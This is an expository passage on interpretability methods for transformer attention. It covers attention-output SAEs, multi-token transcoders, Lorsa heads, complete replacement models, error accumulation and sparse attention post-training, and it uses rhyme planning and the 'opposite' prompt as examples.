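In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers. A feature of such an SAE represents something that has just arrived at a position, whichever heads brought it. Since an attention layer's output is a sum over heads and source positions, the feature's input is too:

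input_f(i) = Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · (e_f · W_O W_V xⱼ) + constant.

Here e_f is the feature's encoder vector, and the weight matrices belong to head h. Each term is the amount that one head contributed to the feature from one position. Researchers used this method to find features that several heads produced jointly, which was early evidence for attention superposition.

The formula takes the attention weights as given, so these SAEs show what information reached a position and where it came from, but not why the heads attended to the source positions.

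*Progress on Attention*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes attribution graphs that combine attention-output SAEs with cross-layer transcoders. Adding the SAEs shows the layer at which information moved and provides a feature for what moved. The researchers found this moderately useful, but less than they had hoped. The new features were often similar to those already in the graph, or easy to guess from them.

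These SAEs also tend to have many dead features, which almost never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) links this to the low effective dimensionality of attention outputs, which vary along fewer independent directions than the residual stream. In layer 7 SAEs that kept 32 features active at a time, 85% to 94% of features were dead, with higher shares in larger SAEs. Keeping 128 features active lowered this to between 50% and 65%. Dead features waste much of the computation used in training, though they don't make the other features wrong.

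### Multi-token transcoders

An attention-output SAE takes its input only after the information has arrived. Jermyn and colleagues' multi-token transcoder instead imitates the whole journey from source to destination:

1. At every source position, an encoder turns the residual stream into feature activations, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has one mixing weight for every head in the layer. The transcoder uses these to combine the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for that feature, which carries its activation to later positions.
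3. At every destination, a decoder turns the activations that have arrived into a prediction of the attention layer's output.

The amount of feature f that arrives at position i is therefore

z_f(i) = Σ_j [Σ_h m_f,h A_h(i, j)] · a_f(j),

where a_f(j) is the feature's activation at the source and m_f,h is its mixing weight for head h. In the example with two heads, a "subject" feature could have mixing weights of 2 and −1. Its combined pattern would then attend only to position 1, so one feature would describe what the two heads do together.

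Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. A common type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before it. No single head has this pattern, because softmax never produces negative weights.

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained another version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Any such restriction would probably worsen the fit somewhat, so this result alone isn't conclusive. But the features also became harder to interpret, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers consider these results moderate evidence for superposition.

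Even a whole layer may be too small a unit for breaking down attention. In another experiment, researchers trained SAEs on the value vectors of all the heads in layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. One SAE for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error, which suggests that heads in different layers share some computation.

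A multi-token transcoder shows what information moves and where, but it doesn't explain why it moves there, because the transcoder only mixes attention patterns A_h taken from the original model's run.

### An attempt to simplify the match

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to model how attention patterns form. They trained new features in which each query feature interacts with just one key feature, rather than with every key feature as in QK attribution. They added up the pairs' scores, applied softmax and compared the result with the real attention pattern.

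This worked only partly. The researchers struggled to get the normalised error down to about 0.25 with a reasonably small number of active features. However many features they trained, only about a thousand contributed much. These matched repeated material, as induction heads do, but some were more specific, matching surnames or syllables in words starting with C or K. The researchers suspected that a match between two single directions was too simple to reproduce attention patterns, and moved on to features with several dimensions.

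### Thousands of small heads

Before these methods, the Anthropic team tried to imitate an attention layer using a much wider layer of simple heads. They found some interpretable heads but couldn't train the layer well. He et al. succeeded with a similar design called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa.

In each layer of Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 original heads with about 6,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces 32 heads with about 32,000. A Lorsa head works as follows:

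1. It computes one number for each source position, v(j) = w_v · xⱼ, which measures how strongly the position contains the one thing this head copies. An original head in Llama-3.1-8B copies 128 numbers.
2. It computes an attention pattern from queries and keys with softmax, as an ordinary head does.
3. It adds up the source values, weighted by attention, to get its activation z(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · v(j).
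4. If its activation is among the largest at that position, it adds its output vector, multiplied by z(i), to the layer's output. Lorsa keeps the top 64 heads in Pythia-160M and the top 128 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Since the activation is a single number, it splits exactly into one contribution per source position. These contributions show where the head got its information.

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M predicts "you" when the text repeats a phrase such as "thank you". Two original heads in layer 5 share this behaviour almost equally, so neither fully accounts for it. In Llama-3.1-8B, six Lorsa heads help with the sum "36+62=". Three of them respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three.

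He and colleagues also measured how many original heads it takes to account for at least 90% of each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M. About half needed only one original head, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. This supports the attention superposition hypothesis, but also shows that many attention units belong mainly to one head.

### How accurate and interpretable is Lorsa?

In tests of different starting weights, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the attention layer's output unexplained. Its errors were generally larger than those of SAEs trained on the same layers. He and colleagues expected this, since an SAE only has to reproduce its own input, whereas Lorsa has to predict an attention layer's output.

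The interpretability test had GPT-4o describe a head or feature and then predict, from the description alone, where it would be active or where its information would come from. In 24 comparisons between groups of 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and SAEs in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Both did worse in deeper layers, and most units of both types were inactive.

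Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features, and they tell us more about how a feature reached its position. In a couplet, for example, an attention-output SAE might have a feature marking that an "-ight" sound has arrived, while a Lorsa head could also have its own rule for where to look for that sound.

### The match remains complicated

Lorsa goes further than the other two designs towards explaining attention, because its heads have their own query and key weights. For the "you" head, He and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the queries or keys and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The query depends mainly on the current token, such as "thank", and the key depends on features for "you" and for the token before it. This explains the whole behaviour, which the original model divides between two heads.

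But Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than how it chooses where to attend. In the Lorsa heads trained on Pythia-160M, queries and keys still have 64 dimensions, the same as in the original heads. Groups of 64 Lorsa heads share the same query and key weights, so the 6,000 heads have only 96 different ways of choosing positions. The reconstruction was much worse when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads, or when there were fewer sets of query and key weights than heads in the original layer. He et al. describe a group that shares these weights as almost identical to an original head, apart from the limit on how many outputs can be active.

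We therefore still have to explain a Lorsa head's attention score by splitting it into pairs of features, which has the same limits as it does for an ordinary head.

A Lorsa head also might not attend where the original model does, because Lorsa is trained to produce the right output, not to reproduce the attention patterns. When He and colleagues reused the original query and key weights unchanged, the unexplained variance rose from about 11.3% to 12.4%, so Lorsa's learned weights are not just copies of the originals.

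This could matter for rhyme planning, because the same sound may appear at both the rhyme word and the line break, as in the later layers of Gemma-3-27B. A Lorsa head could take the sound from the rhyme word and produce nearly the right output, even if the original heads took it from the line break. The graph would then show improvisation even though the model had planned the rhyme. To check, we could change the state at each position in the original model and see which change affects the rhyme.

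### Complete replacement models

He and colleagues first combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model. The resulting graph showed how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too small for them to find more interesting behaviour. They had also looked for Lorsa heads that prepare the query or key for a head in another layer, but their early attempts failed.

Their team, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, has since applied the combination to larger models. In February 2026, it announced "complete replacement models" in the release notes for its software library, *Llamascopium*, along with a paper called *Bridging the Attention Gap*. These models replace every MLP with a transcoder and every attention layer with Lorsa.

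Anyone can now make graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B on the Neuronpedia website (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). One set of Lorsa heads on the site is labeled *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, which indicates about 16,000 heads for layer 13, with 64 active at each position.

Active Lorsa heads are nodes in these graphs, shown as triangles on the website. An influence that crosses positions can therefore appear as a path from one feature through a Lorsa head to another feature, rather than as a single edge.

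According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a user can also select a Lorsa node and see which single features and which pairs of query and key features contributed most to its attention. This is the kind of information QK attribution provides, but for a smaller unit.

As with ordinary heads, the list is separate from an account of what the head copied. The edges into a Lorsa head can add up exactly to its activation only if the attention weights are held constant. A query feature that directed the head's attention would then be in the list but have no edge to the head.

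Qwen3-1.7B is useful for testing Hanna and Ameisen's claim that "near end of line" features direct attention back to the first line. The lists for the relevant Lorsa heads could show whether these features contribute to the queries. The model is less useful for studying backward planning, since Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it in their tests.

### Do the errors accumulate?

An ordinary attribution graph replaces the MLPs but keeps the model's own attention heads, which copy everything the MLPs wrote, including the parts that no feature describes. Lorsa replaces attention as well, so the copying becomes approximate and the next layer receives the errors.

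Small errors at each layer can add up to a poor copy of the whole model. Suppose each replaced component preserves 98% of the information that matters for the answer, and the losses multiply. In a model with 28 layers, replacing only the MLPs would preserve about 57% of that information, and replacing the attention layers too would preserve about 32%. Real errors needn't multiply like this, since some cancel and some don't affect the answer.

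*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) explicitly distinguishes reconstruction from replacement. *Reconstruction* is how closely a substitute's output matches that of the component it replaces, which is what the 11% figure for Lorsa measures. *Replacement* is how closely the whole substitute model matches the original. Researchers can measure replacement by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities or by counting how often their top predictions agree.

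A large gap between the two is likely. Ameisen and colleagues replaced only the MLPs, and their replacement model still agreed with the original on only half of the test prompts. Accumulating errors also led Kamath and colleagues to give up multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs in their graphs.

Researchers could answer this objection by adding the errors back, as Hanna and Ameisen do for transcoders in their local replacement models. With similar corrections for Lorsa, errors wouldn't accumulate from layer to layer on the prompt being studied. But the graph would contain even more error nodes, and the corrections may be wrong once a researcher changes a feature.

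Attention makes interventions particularly risky because a small error can change which position a head attends to most. Suppose a head's scores for two line endings are 5 and 4.5, so their attention weights are 62% and 38%. An error that lowers the higher score by 1 reverses these weights, and the head copies mostly the wrong rhyme. This reversal can happen in a complete replacement model that recomputes its attention, but not in a graph with fixed attention.

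The errors may also be hard to reduce. He et al. found that Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same attention layers tend to do badly on the same layers and tokens, and that their errors point in related directions. Both methods may therefore miss the same part of what attention does. If so, improving only Lorsa's training may not recover it.

The most informative test would be to run a complete replacement model without corrections and compare its predictions with the original's. A researcher could then suppress the same feature in both models, let both recompute their attention, and check whether the same heads change where they attend. The replacement could pass the first test and fail the second, since a model can predict the right word through a different computation.

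### Training a model to attend less

One can retrain a model to use simpler attention instead of approximating its complicated attention. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-2 and OLMo-7B in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*. This paper is the current version of the study that traced the "opposite" prompt in GPT-2, discussed above under its earlier title. The method comes from earlier work on world models, which predict how an environment will change.

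Softmax gives every position some attention, even if the weight is tiny. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to each pair of positions. For a query qᵢ and a key kⱼ, the gate G(i, j) is 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and otherwise 0, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The head's output becomes

output(i) = Σⱼ G(i, j) · A(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ.

If the gate is closed, the head copies nothing from j to i. The rest of the head works as before, so training can start from the original model's weights.

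During training, the method minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss (the error in predicting the next token) below a chosen limit. It increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is under the limit and reduces it when the loss is too high. Draye and colleagues also found it helpful to train the new model to match the original's predicted probabilities.

| Model | Original loss | Loss after training | Pairs with open gates |
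|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Retraining makes both models slightly worse at predicting the next token. On average, GPT-2 gives the correct token about 2% less probability than before, and OLMo about 5% less. Draye and colleagues had set the loss limits slightly above the original losses, since a stricter limit can slow training. OLMo's results on a selection of standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. Draye and colleagues say that larger models, and tasks that need dense or long-range attention, require more study.

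The gates close most connections. In a 64-token text, a head in the retrained GPT-2 has fewer than ten open pairs on average, so it copies nothing to most positions. When the model had to repeat a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original GPT-2.

### What happens to the attribution graph

To test the effect on attribution graphs, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and retrained GPT-2. They measured how much of each edge passed through a component by blocking all paths through it and recording the change. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed an average of 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of an edge's attribution. This calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours, because pairs with closed gates contribute exactly zero.

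In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five query–key pairs accounted for 80% of the attribution between the "large" features and the output "small". All five worked in parallel in late layers, copying information from "large" directly to the last position. In the original model, more than forty heads together accounted for the same share.

This largely solves the problem of finding which heads carried an edge, but only for the retrained model. Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the method's main drawback. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and two models can make similar predictions in different ways. For example, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one of them with a penalty on attention, and both gave correct answers. The ordinary transformer spread information about each digit over all positions, while the penalized one attended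 to the digits it had to add and then to the carry only when there was one.

The five pairs in the retrained GPT-2 therefore don't show that most of the original's forty heads were unnecessary. Much of the computation in attention may be redundant, as Draye and colleagues suggest, or the other heads may have done useful work that the retrained model now does elsewhere. One could test this by keeping only the corresponding heads in the original GPT-2 and checking whether it still answers "small".

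The penalty on open pairs might even remove rhyme planning, the behaviour under study. Planning a rhyme at the line break requires two open pairs, one to bring the rhyme there and another to use it later. Improvising requires only one, because the model goes back to the rhyme word directly, so training that penalises every open pair could favour improvisation. Draye and colleagues tested tasks such as repeating names and choosing a larger number, which don't show whether this happens.

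Having fewer routes also doesn't explain why the model uses them. Draye and colleagues computed their edges with attention held constant, as in other attribution graphs. To find out why the five pairs were active, they had to separately measure how other features affected the queries and keys. Features for the quotation marks around "large" mainly affected the queries, while "opposite" and "large" features affected the keys. This was easier in the sparse model because there were only five pairs to examine.

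The component scores can also miss the influence of a position whose gate is closed. The formula applies softmax to all the positions before it applies the gates, so a position with a closed gate still competes for attention and can reduce what the head copies from the others. The scores treat the closed pair as having no effect because the head copied nothing between them.
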